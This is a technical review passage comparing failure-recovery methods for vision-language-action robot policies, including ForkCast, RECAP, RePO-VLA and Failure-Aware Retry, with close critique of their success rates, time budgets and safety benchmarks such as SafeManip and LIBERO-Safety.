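An alarm does not show whether a repair would work better than carrying on. Wen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ForkCast*, predict the outcome of each option and compare them. The robot can continue with the policy's own actions, change the camera's viewpoint and get new actions from the policy, or have a motion planner bring the hand to the object and close the gripper. The system chooses among them as follows:

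1. The head camera moves through a set of viewpoints while software estimates the position of the target object.
2. The system prepares a movement for each option. It drops an option if it can't construct it, for example because the motion planner finds no collision-free path.
3. A world model predicts, for each option, an encoding of the head camera's image 64 steps later.
4. A second network turns each predicted encoding into a progress score. The robot takes the option with the highest score and, in a tie, continues with the policy's own actions.
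5. The robot executes 32 policy actions, or the planned grasp, and the process repeats.

To train both networks, the researchers ran every available option from the same moment and recorded what happened. The target for the progress score is

ρ = max(0, 1 − *d*/*d*<sub>ref</sub>),

where *d* is usually the distance between the object and its goal, and *d*<sub>ref</sub> is a reference distance shared by all options from that moment. ForkCast therefore needs no alarm or alarm threshold, because continuing is one of the options it scores.

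This measure captures little of the progress a robot makes while approaching an object, because the object has not moved yet. In 14 of 30 decisions that Wen and colleagues checked, all options made equal progress, mostly for this reason. In the other 16, ForkCast chose the best option 12 times, compared with 6 times for a random choice.

In these tests, ForkCast seems to be limited mainly by its available repairs. It succeeded in 30.0% of simulated runs with a hidden or displaced object. Wen and colleagues also tested a version that tried every option in the simulator and took the one with the most measured progress. That version succeeded in 31.7% of runs, so better predictions would add little without better options or a better measure of progress.

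### Changing the instruction

*VLA-Corrector* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) leaves the repair to the frozen policy and changes only its instruction. A small network uses a short history of camera images, robot-state readings and executed actions to estimate the risk of failure and whether the robot is approaching, aligning with, grasping, moving or placing the object. If the estimated risk stays at or above 0.40 for four checks in a row, the system discards the rest of the current action chunk. It then adds "Immediate recovery:" to the instruction, followed by a direction that suits the stage. If the estimate of the stage is uncertain, the system adds a general direction instead. It restores the original instruction after the recovery.

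The repair depends on the policy following the added words, and published results that Liu, Cheng and colleagues collected suggest that it may not always do so. The LIBERO-Pro benchmark alters familiar LIBERO tasks, in some cases by changing the instruction to name a different object. With these changed instructions, π0.5 succeeded in at most 1% of runs in each of three task groups. The model may have learned to connect each scene with one task and to give little weight to the instruction.

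VLA-Corrector keeps the original task and only adds advice, which is easier for the policy to handle than a new task. The LIBERO-Pro results are a more serious problem for a planner that has to give new tasks. If the planner instructs a policy with this weakness to move the glass aside, the arm may well make its usual movement toward the bowl.

### Calling a separate recovery policy

Developers can avoid this problem by training other networks for the repairs. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCoVLA*, train a small corrective policy for each known type of failure. It adjusts the frozen policy's action instead of replacing it. The robot executes

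*a* = Π(*a*<sub>b</sub> + β*a*<sub>r</sub>),

where *a*<sub>b</sub> is the frozen policy's action and *a*<sub>r</sub> is the correction. The value of β is 1 when the system has detected a known failure and 0 otherwise, and Π keeps the result within the robot's allowed range of actions.

The corrective policies are trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. A vision-language model first reviews failed runs and identifies the type of failure, the objects involved and the relevant rewards, such as those for approaching, grasping or placing an object. A fixed program then combines these rewards and adds conditions. For example, moving a dropped can toward the bin earns no reward until the gripper holds the can. Average success in simulation was 66.7% with these conditions, 48.3% when all the selected rewards applied from the start, and 36.7% with the frozen policy alone.

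Recova uses a second VLA for recovery on real robots. It receives a written repair instruction in place of the task instruction, so one network can learn many repairs, such as pushing down a stuck ring or standing up a fallen mahjong tile. Both policies stay fixed during each round of data collection and are trained further between rounds. If the recovery policy has not been trained on the required repair, or if its attempt fails, a person takes over and demonstrates the repair.

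### Whether the gain comes from the repair or from extra time

A robot may succeed more often just because it has more time, so a fair comparison uses the same time limit with and without repair. The table lists the success rates and the time allowed.

| System and test | Without repair | With repair | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtrack, SmolVLA, simulation | 61.0% | 68.4% | Same: 1,040 steps, including retreats |
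| Backtrack, π0.5, simulation | 94.7% | 96.3% | Same: 1,040 steps, including retreats |
| Backtrack, π0-FAST, simulation | 85.3% | 92.4% | Same: 1,040 steps, including retreats |
| ForkCast, disturbed scenes, simulation | 13.3% | 30.0% | Same 240 arm steps, but computing and camera movement are extra |
| VLA-Corrector, disturbed scenes, simulation | 70.9% | 80.2% | 280 steps of normal execution, and up to 100 actions per recovery |
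| ReCoVLA, real robot | 26.7% | 61.7% | Same: twice the average human demonstration |
| Recova, real robots | 77.5% | 87.5% | A new attempt after each successful recovery |

Backtrack has the clearest evidence. Each figure comes from 2,500 runs on LIBERO-Long, and retreats count toward the step limit. Doubling that limit from 520 to 1,040 steps raised the plain policies' success by only 2.3 to 3.7 points, and the table's figures without repair already include that increase.

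Landeg and Tambe chose the settings on three of their five sets of random runs. On the other two, the gains were 7.2 points for SmolVLA, 7.4 for π0-FAST and 0.7 for π0.5, so the benefit for π0.5 is uncertain. They also did not separate the effect of moving the arm back from that of sampling new actions, and sampling new actions may sometimes be enough on its own.

Out of 60 disturbed runs, the plain policy completed 8, a fixed rule that used the motion planner's grasp completed 13, and ForkCast completed 18. The 95% intervals for ForkCast (20–43%) and the fixed rule (13–34%) overlap widely, so the benefit of choosing between repairs is unproven. The fixed rule also raised success in undisturbed runs from 53% to 70%, so part of the gain in disturbed runs may come from the motion planner grasping better than the policy.

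The comparison for VLA-Corrector is harder to interpret. Song, Qian and colleagues cap normal execution at 280 steps and allow up to 100 actions for each recovery. If those actions don't count toward the cap, one recovery gives the robot up to 36% more time. The policy also receives new images every three actions during a recovery, instead of every five, which may help by itself. None of the three configurations tested interrupts the policy in the same way without changing the instruction, so the results don't show whether the added words caused the gain.

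The rise from 70.9% to 80.2% also applies only to the hardest of five conditions, which combines noisy actions with 10-centimetre shifts of the object and the goal. A version whose checks used exact positions from the simulator reached 82.6%. With the learned check, the average over all five conditions rose from 81.1% to 86.9%, while success without disturbances barely changed. On a real robot, Song, Qian and colleagues report a rise from 82.5% to 88.3%, which is seven more successes in 120 trials and could be chance.

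In ReCoVLA's physical trials, the robot succeeded in 37 of 60 attempts with recovery and 16 of 60 without it, under the same time limit. Corrective policies trained with a general reward for the whole task gave no average improvement on the real robot, so adding a learned correction was not enough by itself. A trial also ended if the robot collided with its surroundings or the wrong object, so a recovery that knocked over the glass would not have counted as a success.

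Recova's recovery skills raised success from 62 to 70 of 80 real-robot trials. Most of the improvement over the original policy, which succeeded in 19 of 80, came from additional training. After a successful recovery, the robot starts the task again, so part of the gain from 62 to 70 may come from this second attempt if the policy without recovery skills did not get one.

A larger problem with Recova's simulated results is that a recovery program can take over after the policy has used up its step budget and complete the task itself. Liu, Cheng and colleagues took the competing results from earlier publications. Recova's lead on the MolmoSpaces benchmark, 64.9% against 38.0%, therefore doesn't show how much the repairs would add given equal time.

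### How replanning goes wrong

The system may choose the wrong repair because it misidentified the failure. On the real robot, ReCoVLA's vision-language model identified the right failure type in 99 of 117 cases, or 85%. It only had to choose among the known failures for the current task, and the soda-can task had just two. All 117 cases contained a known failure, so the figure doesn't measure false alarms or missed failures. When ReCoVLA meets an unknown failure, it lets the original policy continue, which is reasonable if a can is lying on the floor but not if a bowl is rolling toward the edge.

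A correct diagnosis can also be out of date by the time the robot acts. ReCoVLA's model receives five images taken 15 seconds apart, which is enough to find a can that has come to rest. ForkCast needs about 1.4 seconds to predict and compare its options, and in that time a bowl rolling at 0.2 metres per second travels about 29 centimetres. Moving the camera adds to the delay, and raising it took about 5 seconds on the real robot. In ForkCast's simulated slip test, the object moved 4 centimetres, and this happened more than a second before the first decision if the robot runs at 20 steps per second or slower. The test therefore shows little about objects still moving when the robot decides. Software could reduce such errors by locating the bowl again just before the hand closes and cancelling the grasp if the bowl has moved.

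Retries can continue indefinitely. The policies in Yu and Qiu's tests often got stuck in repetition loops, and a behaviour tree can also cause a loop. If the pick-up action keeps failing and the bowl stays where it is, every pass through the tree starts the same action again. A counter can stop this, but the developer must decide what happens when the count runs out. Backtrack lets the policy continue alone after three retreats, while Recova requests a full human demonstration after two consecutive interventions.

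Allowing more retries doesn't necessarily help. When Landeg and Tambe varied the limit on retreats from one to five, π0.5's success rate changed by at most 0.6 percentage points, although the test was too small to rule out a difference of several points. Repeated attempts also give the robot more chances to do damage.

The planner may choose a sensible step that the policy can't carry out, such as moving a glass that is out of reach. ForkCast avoids some of these cases by dropping any option for which the motion planner finds no path. Recova keeps a list of repairs that its recovery policy was trained on, but a listed repair can still fail in a particular scene.

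The robot therefore has to check each repair before it resumes the task, but the check can be wrong. Suppose a repair works 75% of the time and the check correctly judges 77% of successful repairs and 77% of failed ones, where 77% was Guardian's overall accuracy on a real arm. Then about 9% of the repairs that pass the check have failed, and the policy resumes in a scene it may not be able to handle. The check also rejects 23% of successful repairs, so the robot tries to fix a problem it has already solved.

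## Training policies to recover

Developers can train the policy itself to recover instead of building repairs around a frozen policy. The same network then carries the bowl and retrieves it after a drop. This training requires examples of recovering from mistakes, which ordinary demonstrations rarely contain because the people steering the robot try to do the task cleanly. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations. Only 3.7% of the episodes contained a recovery, which the paper defines as a return to an earlier state for another try. About 17% contained a correction that moved the task forward from the mistake.

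### How errors grow with the length of a task

Each action changes the next image the policy receives, so small errors can build up. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), a web article on the company's training method, explains that each unfamiliar scene makes another, larger mistake more likely.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give limits on how bad this can get. Suppose a task has *T* steps, each with a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let ε be the policy's error rate, measured in the situations that the expert gets into. Under plain imitation, the policy's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most

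*T*²ε.

The limit grows with the square of *T* because an error can happen at any of the *T* steps, and once the policy has left the expert's path, it may go wrong at every remaining step. With 400 steps (20 seconds at 20 steps per second) and one error per 10,000 steps, the limit is 16 steps' worth of cost. Doubling the length of the task raises the limit to 64.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

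1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run that policy and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain, and repeat.

The policy now trains on its own mistakes. After enough rounds, the procedure yields a policy whose extra cost is at most about

*uT*ε,

where ε is now the error rate in situations that the learned policies reach, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If *u* is 10, the limit in the example is 0.4 steps' worth of cost, and doubling the task only doubles it to 0.8.

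Whether this helps depends on *u*. If a bowl slips and lands upright, an expert can pick it up within a few seconds, so the mistake adds little. If the bowl smashes, the mistake is irreversible and every remaining step has a cost, even if the expert takes over. Then *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound again grows with the square of the task's length. The linear bound therefore applies only to tasks in which mistakes can be corrected quickly.

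### Corrections from a person who takes over

DAgger's third step is awkward with a robot arm because the expert would have to specify the exact movement they would have made at hundreds of moments while the policy controlled the arm. In a variant called HG-DAgger (for "human-gated"), a person watches the policy, takes over when it starts to go wrong, and controls the arm until the task is back on track. Training then uses these corrections along with the original demonstrations.

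In RaC, an operator who takes over first returns the robot to a state that was common in the demonstrations, then completes the current step. If the gripper is wedged against the side of the bowl, the operator backs it off and lifts it above the bowl before grasping again. An HG-DAgger operator might instead work the fingers around the rim from where they are. The episode ends once the step is complete, because later steps would start from a situation that the policy did not reach by itself.

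Backing off undoes progress, so an expert concerned only with efficiency would avoid it. Hu and colleagues argue that backing off is worth teaching because it is easy. Many positions above a bowl are good starting points for a grasp, while only a few finger positions hold it securely, so a rough movement is enough to return to a good starting point. Once the policy can return reliably, it can try several times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which reaches 94% after four attempts when *p* = 0.5. This formula assumes that attempts are independent, but the repetition loops in Yu and Qiu's tests suggest that policies often repeat the same mistake.

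The RaC software helps operators by overlaying the camera image with a map of where the grippers spent their time in the original demonstrations. The map covers only the grippers, so an operator can return a gripper to a familiar position and still leave the policy with an unfamiliar scene, such as an upside-down bowl. Operators also step in when failure looks imminent, which prevents some drops, so the training data may contain few examples of a bowl that has already fallen.

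The best-known result comes from a two-armed robot hanging a shirt on a hanger. A policy trained on 5 hours of RaC data completed 78% of 60 trials, while an earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, needed about 89 hours of demonstrations to reach 75%. This comparison supports the paper's claim of a tenfold saving in data, but the two systems used different robots in different laboratories. Hu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by collecting more plain demonstrations on their own robot, and RaC still had a large advantage, using data at least twice as efficiently. RaC also consistently beat their version of HG-DAgger.

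They also report that success rises in proportion to the number of recoveries in a run, and compare this to language models doing better when they reason for longer. The evidence is a correlation across successive rounds of training. Policies from later rounds recovered more often, but they had also trained on more data of every kind, so the correlation can't show how much of the improvement came from the recoveries.

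### RECAP: learning from the robot's own runs

People can only correct the mistakes they notice, and their time is expensive. A robot's own runs are cheaper, but a policy that simply copied them would learn its old mistakes again. RECAP, the method that Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, in *π∗0.6*, describe, deals with this by grading the actions first. Physical Intelligence used it to turn π0.6 into the model π∗0.6. It works as follows:

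1. The robot attempts the task many times, and people label each run as a success or a failure. In some runs, an operator also takes over to correct mistakes.
2. Each step earns a reward of −1. The final step earns 0 if the run succeeded and a large penalty if it failed.
3. A network called the value function, *V*, learns to predict from the images and the instruction how much reward is still to come. In a successful run, this is minus the number of steps left.
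4. For each stretch of *N* steps, software computes the advantage, *A* = *r*<sub>*t*</sub> + … + *r*<sub>*t*+*N*−1</sub> + *V*(*o*<sub>*t*+*N*</sub>) − *V*(*o*<sub>*t*</sub>), where *r* is the reward and *o* the observation.
5. If the advantage exceeds a threshold chosen for the task, the actions get the label "positive", and otherwise "negative". Human corrections always get "positive".
6. The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with the label as a few extra words in its input.
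7. In use, the input always contains the label "positive", which steers the policy toward the better actions it has learned.

The robot then collects new runs with the improved policy, and the cycle repeats. Each round, both networks restart from their original pre-trained weights, because they could drift if training continued from the last round's weights.

While a run is in progress, the advantage is the number of steps by which the robot beat the value function's prediction. Suppose the value function predicts 200 more steps when the arm lifts the bowl. If it predicts 150 more after another 50 steps, the advantage is 0. If the bowl has slipped by then and the prediction is 400, the advantage is −250. If the arm then goes straight to the bowl and grasps it, and the prediction 50 steps later is 300, those actions score +50, although the run as a whole has gone badly. RECAP can therefore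 identify and encourage a good recovery in a bad run, which a single label for the whole run could not do.

The value function also has to identify the cause of a failure. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that struggles to fit a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, into an espresso machine because it picked the part up at the wrong angle. The predicted value should fall at the bad grasp, before the robot struggles with the insertion. This only works if the bad grasp is visible in the images.

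Amin and colleagues tested π∗0.6 on a two-armed robot that made espresso drinks, folded laundry and assembled cardboard boxes. They measured success rate and throughput, or successes per hour. Compared with a version trained on demonstrations but not on its own runs, π∗0.6 more than doubled throughput for espresso and varied laundry, the two hardest tasks, and cut failures by about half. Its final success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry. Most of the remaining failures in box assembly were timeouts.

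The web article claims that the success rate in espresso making also more than doubled. If the final rate was above 90%, the earlier rate must have been below 50%, and failures must have fallen at least fivefold. That conflicts with the paper's "about a factor of two", which seems the safer figure to use.

The robot also made espresso drinks continuously for 13 hours, according to the paper, though the article gives the times as 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., which is 18 hours. The length of a run doesn't show how often the robot failed, because a robot that spoiled one drink in ten and carried on could run just as long. In other demonstrations, it folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for over two hours and assembled 59 chocolate boxes in a factory.

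In an experiment on a single kind of failure, the researchers laid T-shirts on the table in a way that often led the earlier policy to fold them with the collar in the wrong place. After two rounds of 600 runs each, without any human corrections, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. This is good evidence that RECAP can remove a particular failure if the robot can practise the task hundreds of times. However, shirts are easy to practise on because mistakes don't damage them.

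None of these figures is a recovery rate. Success could rise because the policy repairs more of its mistakes, makes fewer, or works faster and so has time for another try. The results don't separate these improvements, so they can't be compared with the recovery rates from LIBERO-Recover or from Yu and Qiu's inexpensive arm. The researchers also tested each policy in the setting where they had collected its training runs. Physical Intelligence has since moved on from π∗0.6 to π0.7.

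RECAP relies on people to judge every run, step in to correct mistakes, and reset the scene between attempts. For box assembly, each round used 600 autonomous runs and 360 with human corrections. T-shirt folding used 300 autonomous runs per round and no corrections. Retraining took 200 GPU-hours on average. The policy's weights stay fixed while it acts, so it improves only when it is retrained.

### Failures made on purpose

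Waiting for a robot to fail is slow, and a good policy may rarely fail in the most instructive ways. A simulator can produce failures in bulk. *FailSafe* (Lin, Duan and colleagues, 2025) starts with a motion planner that completes a task by moving the hand through a series of poses. The software shifts one pose or freezes the arm for a while, and keeps the run if the task then fails. It pairs a pose from the failed run with one from the correct run and uses the difference between them as the proposed repair. It then replays the task with both the mistake and the repair, and keeps the pair only if the task succeeds.

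Three tasks with cubes yielded about 131,000 pairs of failures and repairs. The replay is a strength because it ensures that each repair has worked at least once. But the errors are mostly in the arm's path, and each repair is a single movement of the hand. The method would not generate the steps for turning over a bowl or moving a glass that has ended up on the plate.

Lin and colleagues trained a separate vision-language model instead of using this data to retrain the policies. Every ten steps, the model takes control, checks for signs of failure and moves the arm if it finds any. In simulation, average success on the three tasks rose from 78.7% to 82.7% for π0-FAST, from 14.7% to 37.3% for OpenVLA, and from 90.7% to 98.7% for OpenVLA-OFT. Each task's success rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests 25 runs per task. If so, π0-FAST's gain is three more successes in 75 runs, all in pushing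 a cube. Only OpenVLA's gain, 17 more successes, is clearly more than chance.

Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RePO-VLA*, put the recoveries into the policy itself, and built a benchmark called FRBench to test the result. A recording of a recovery contains both the mistake and its repair, and a policy that imitates the whole recording learns to do both. Training therefore has two stages. The first adds only the repairs, cutting away whatever came before them. In the second stage, the policy sees complete recordings in which every moment has a value between 0 and 1:

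- Successful runs and repairs get 1.
- The actions that led into a mistake get 0.
- In a run that failed and never recovered, the value is *V*(1 − *t*/*T*)³, where *V* measures how closely the run resembles successful ones, *t* is the current step and *T* the length of the run.

Cubing leaves a moment halfway through a failed run with only an eighth of *V*. The early approach to the bowl therefore keeps some value, but the fumbled ending keeps almost none. As in RECAP, the policy receives the value as an extra input during training, and in use this input is always set to 1.

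Liufu and colleagues say the first stage helps because it avoids causal confusion, in which the policy learns to treat the earlier mistake as a cue for the repair. This explanation is doubtful, because their policy receives only the current observation, not earlier ones. The simpler explanation is that cutting the recording removes bad actions that the policy would otherwise copy. In towel folding, adding uncut recordings lowered success from 40% to zero, while adding cut ones left it at 40%.

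FRBench contains 23,453 simulated episodes across 46 two-armed tasks. In 6,392 of these episodes, the robot fails and then recovers. To create the failures, the software closes the gripper too early, opens it during a lift, or shifts or rotates the hand before a grasp. A planner with access to the simulator's exact state then plans the recovery. The main test in simulation covers ten tasks and holds the gripper open for about a second just as it should be closing. With this disturbance, π0.5 completed 15% of runs and RePO-VLA 37% in tidy scenes and 43% in randomised ones.

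According to the paper, each task had 50 runs. But all 20 of RePO-VLA's results under disturbance are multiples of 10%, so they probably rest on ten runs per task. The results for π0.5 are multiples of 2%, which fits 50 runs. The gain is too large to be due to chance, but we can conclude little from the results for individual tasks. The comparison is also uneven, because RePO-VLA trained on staged failures of this general kind, while π0.5 trained only on successes.

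The most striking number in the paper, a rise from 20% to 75%, comes from real arms. A person disturbed the robot once per run, for example by moving the object or forcing it to slip. The figures cover two tasks, pouring water and folding a towel, with ten runs each, so they mean 4 successes in 20 against 15 in 20. They also required four times the usual amount of recovery data. With the usual 50 recoveries per task, and two more tasks included, the results were much more modest:

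| Real arms, one disturbance per run | π0.5 | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks, 50 recoveries each | 20% | 37.5% | 30% |
| Two tasks, 50 recoveries each | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| The same two tasks, twice the recoveries | – | – | 65% |
| The same two tasks, four times the recoveries | – | – | 75% |

Liufu and colleagues acknowledge that the second stage slightly reduced performance when there was little data, but the values seem to matter a great deal when there is more. In towel folding, a policy trained on the enlarged data with the values succeeded in 7 of 10 disturbed runs, compared with 2 of 10 for a policy trained on the same data without them. Ten runs are too few to be sure, but the result would help explain why the policies in LIBERO-Recover gained so little from imitating human recoveries.

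The extra input also affects the policy less than its role suggests. In another 30 towel runs per setting, the policy succeeded 73% of the time with the input set high and 47% of the time with it set to 0.

Liufu and colleagues also compared RePO-VLA with RECAP, using an open-source reproduction of RECAP's offline part and the same number of recovery episodes. Under disturbance, RePO-VLA succeeded in 13 of 20 runs and RECAP in 12. Without disturbance, RePO-VLA succeeded in 14 and RECAP in 15. The similar results are unsurprising, because both methods label actions as good or bad and then prompt the policy for good ones when it runs.

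### Learning between attempts

The methods so far finish training before the robot starts work. Hao, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *FAR*, change the policy's weights between one attempt and the next. Their Failure-Aware Retry has no connection with Failure-Aware Recovery, the gripper monitor described earlier. After a failed attempt, the arm returns to its starting pose and everything else stays where it is. The software then does the following:

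1. A value function, trained beforehand, rates each moment of the failed attempt. The action chunks after which the value fell most become the bad examples.
2. For the same moments, the policy proposes other chunks. The software discards those that are almost the same as the bad one or very different from it, and keeps the ones that a second network rates highest as good examples.
3. Ten small training steps make the good chunks more likely than the bad ones. This takes a few seconds.
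4. The robot tries again with the new weights and with small random changes added to its movements.

The training steps minimise

−log σ(β[ℓ(*a*<sup>−</sup>) − ℓ(*a*<sup>+</sup>)]),

where *a*<sup>−</sup> and *a*<sup>+</sup> are the bad and good chunks and ℓ is the policy's error in reconstructing a chunk from noise, which is small for chunks that the policy is likely to produce. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how hard the update pushes. The penalty shrinks as the policy gets worse at producing the bad chunk and better at producing the good one.

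The good examples are essential. When Hao and colleagues trained only against the bad chunks, success averaged 61% over six test settings, below the 68% from retrying without learning. On a door-opening task, success fell from 81% to 44%, so ten steps in the wrong direction are apparently enough to damage a policy.

In simulation, Failure-Aware Retry's headline gain of 17.6 percentage points is for up to five attempts compared with a single one. On average, one attempt succeeded in about 50% of cases, plain retrying in 62%, and Failure-Aware Retry in 67%. So roughly 12 of the 17.6 points came from trying again and 5 from the new method, and part of those 5 came from the random changes. Over the six settings, plain retrying reached 68.3%, random changes alone 72.0%, learning alone 72.8%, and both together 74.9%. On a real arm, with up to three attempts, the gain over a single attempt was 11.7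 points, or seven more successes in 60 runs.

These were small policies, each trained from scratch for one task, so it is unclear how well ten training steps would work on a large VLA. The robot also needs a way to detect failure. In the experiments, the test environment and a time limit provided that signal, but a robot in a kitchen would need one of the monitors described earlier, which can raise false alarms. A false alarm would waste time and also train the policy against actions that had been working.

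The method suits a bowl that has come to rest within reach, but it leaves a knocked-over glass where it fell. The random changes that help the arm find a better grasp can also push it into nearby objects. Hao and colleagues say the safety of this exploration needs more work. Each retry also runs an untested policy.

### What the tests count as a success

In all five cases, the people who developed the method also tested it, which can bias the results. Liufu and colleagues took the most care to limit this bias. In their tests on a real arm, the person running the robot did not know which policy was in control, and the type and timing of each disturbance followed a schedule set in advance.

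| Method | Failures in the tests | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|
| RaC | The policy's own | Steps and whole tasks completed |
| RECAP | The policy's own, some from deliberately awkward starts | Tasks completed to a set quality, and successes per hour |
| FailSafe | The policy's own, though the training failures were staged | Tasks completed |
| RePO-VLA | Staged by software or by a person | Tasks completed after one disturbance |
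| Failure-Aware Retry | The policy's own | Tasks completed within the allowed attempts |

Staged failures make a comparison fairer because every policy faces the same problem at the same point in the task, but they resemble the training data more closely than everyday accidents do. RePO-VLA limits its claims to the kinds of failure it covered, and excludes severe occlusion and the misuse of tools. A policy's own failures are more realistic, but a better policy has fewer of them, and they may be of a different kind. Overall success therefore can't show how well a policy recovers.

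None of these scores separates safe recoveries from unsafe ones. Hu and colleagues describe a simulated run in which a policy trained only on demonstrations pressed with excessive force until a part went in, and the run counted as a success. RECAP comes closest to penalising such behaviour, because the people who judge box assembly look for damage to the box. Its reward otherwise depends on speed and completion. An arm that brushes past the glass reaches the bowl sooner than one that goes round, so unless the run is labelled a failure, the rougher movement gets the higher advantage and the "positive" label.

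This matters more for training than for testing, because in training the policy learns to repeat the rough movement. RaC and Failure-Aware Retry have a similar weakness, since both can add a policy's successful runs to the training data. Developers could reduce the problem by labelling any run that breaks a safety limit as a failure, even if the robot completed the task. RECAP's reward can already use such a label. The value function would then need recorded examples of violations to learn which movements lead to them.

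## How a recovery can cause harm

Recovering from a drop can be more dangerous than the drop itself. A dropped bowl often comes to rest on the table without doing any harm, and the robot just loses some time. To recover, the arm leaves the path that people demonstrated and moves through a scene that the drop has just changed, often several times in a row.

### Dangers of trying again

People also respond to accidents. If the bowl rolls toward the table edge, someone nearby may reach to catch it while the arm is heading for the same spot. Nobody had a reason to put a hand there during the ordinary task. With the 0.62-second delay worked out earlier for π0.5, an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 31 centimetres before a new camera image can change its course.

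Retries can become more forceful. Suppose the fingers keep slipping off a wet rim, and the software wrongly classifies each slip as a grasp that was too high and aims 3 millimetres lower on the next try. Once the fingers touch the table, the arm can't reach its target, so it presses down with a force that grows with the remaining distance. If it presses with 20 newtons for every millimetre, four such corrections raise the force from zero to 240 newtons, which is above the 200-newton limit in Fan and colleagues' benchmark.

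Much smaller forces can do damage when the arm pushes aside an object that isn't part of the task. A push of about 0.7 newtons at the rim tips over an empty 300-gram glass that is 12 centimetres tall and 6 centimetres wide at the base, unless the glass slides first. An arm that takes the shortest path to the bowl can therefore knock the glass over while staying far below a force limit meant for hard impacts.

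The fall may also have damaged or dirtied the bowl. A cracked bowl can look intact from above, and the policy will then grip it as it learned to grip whole bowls, which may break it between the gripper's fingers. If the bowl holds together until it reaches the plate, the attempt counts as a success, even though someone may then eat from a cracked bowl. A bowl that lands on the floor unbroken still needs washing, but a policy told to put it on the plate will put it there dirty.

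A false alarm can cause the accident that recovery is meant to fix. If the monitor wrongly detects an empty gripper, the robot usually starts by opening its fingers to grasp again, which drops the bowl it is holding. When failures are rare, most alarms can be false.

Whether stopping is safe in these cases depends on where the arm stops. If it freezes while pressing someone's hand against the table, the hand stays trapped. If it stops with the bowl half gripped beyond the table edge, the bowl may slip out later, when nobody is watching.

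### What a success label leaves out

Training a policy to complete tasks does not remove these dangers, because a success label does not record how much force the arm used or whether it knocked over a glass. Wan and colleagues explain that in simulated benchmarks such as LIBERO, the label comes from a true-or-false check on the final state.

*SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a policy can get better at completing tasks without breaking safety rules less often. It counts violations per "triggered event", a moment when a safety rule applies, such as when the gripper closes on an object or lets it go, because a policy that does more has more chances to break a rule. It compares three ways of training GR00T N1.5 on the same 50 simulated household tasks. Success ranged from 17.8% to 54.7%, but violations per triggered event stayed between 0.049 and 0.055, with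 overlapping uncertainty ranges.

The better-trained policy broke about a quarter fewer rules in total, but only because it got into fewer situations where a rule applied. More training on the task can also make drops less likely but spills more likely. Violations of the rule to keep a stable grasp fell from 4.4% to 2.5% of opportunities, while violations of the rule to get objects or liquids into the intended container rose from 3.8% to 8.2%.

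Adding a long list of safety instructions to the task did not work well either. Success fell from 43.9% to 6.9%, while the share of runs with a violation fell only from 71.8% to 65.1%. Elsewhere the paper reports a success rate of 54.7% and a violation rate of 35.5% for the same policy, so the absolute numbers are uncertain. The comparison still suggests that the instructions mostly stopped the policy from doing the task. They included pausing, retracting and regrasping after a slip, but the policy had probably never learned to connect such words with movements.

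### Counting violations

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 75 simulated tasks in which safety is part of the score. Sixty involve physical hazards, such as obstacles on the table or a human hand holding something in mid-air. The other 15 test whether a model refuses dangerous instructions. The robot commits a physical violation if it touches an object marked off limits or if its gripper presses on a delicate object with more than a set force. The run ends at the first violation and counts as a failure.

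Eight VLAs were trained on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations covering 40 of the 60 physical tasks. The researchers kept the hardest 20 tasks for testing. The table shows how often π0.5, the best policy overall, completed the task without a violation. Each figure comes from 150 runs.

| Type of task | Familiar conditions | Things moved or moving | Features absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
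| Grasping an object by a safe part | 79% | 59% | 35% |
| Interacting with a person | 85% | 89% | 83% |
| Avoiding obstacles on the table | 58% | 63% | 57% |
| Avoiding a hand that holds an object | 55% | 59% | 51% |

In the hardest tasks with a hand, π0.5 succeeded in 51.3% of runs, collided in 10.0% and failed without a collision in the other 38.7%. Cui and colleagues observed arms that hesitated, swung back and forth or went for the wrong object. Still, a collision in one run out of ten is a lot when the obstacle is a hand, and a motion planner that knew the exact scene had none. Learning only from safe demonstrations was not enough to prevent collisions. When the number of demonstrations per task increased from 50 to 500, the collision rate fell from 12.7% to 10.0%, but that is only 15 collisions instead of 19, which could easily be chance.

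When the researchers rearranged the objects on the table, π0.5's success rate hardly changed (58.0% to 56.3%), but its collision rate rose from 2.7% to 6.3%. The percentages fit 300 runs per condition, which would mean 19 collisions instead of 8. This was the largest increase among six kinds of change, so chance may have exaggerated it. But a dropped bowl also rearranges the table, and a policy that still completes its task afterwards may collide with things more often while doing so.

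LIBERO-Safety ends a run as soon as the robot does something unsafe, so it can't show what the robot would have done next, such as whether an arm that brushed a glass would have backed away or kept pushing. A policy can still miss a grasp harmlessly and try again within a run, but the collision rates don't separate collisions during these retries from those during first attempts.

Tests of dangerous instructions matter for systems in which a model writes its own repair steps, such as "push the glass aside". Cui and colleagues found that RoboBrain2.0 and RynnBrain-CoP refused 80% and 56% of openly malicious instructions, respectively, but only 20% and 36% of those whose danger was subtle. The score covers only dangerous instructions, so a model that refused everything would score 100%.

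SafeManip keeps watching after a violation. Its rules describe the whole course of a run, and one of them explicitly requires a recovery:

□(MechHit → ◇(Retract ∧ ◇Recovered)).

Here □ means "at every moment" and ◇ means "at some later point". If a closing drawer hits an obstacle, such as the rim of a bowl that sticks out, the robot must pull back and then reopen the drawer. In practice the monitor replaces "at some later point" with a five-second deadline.

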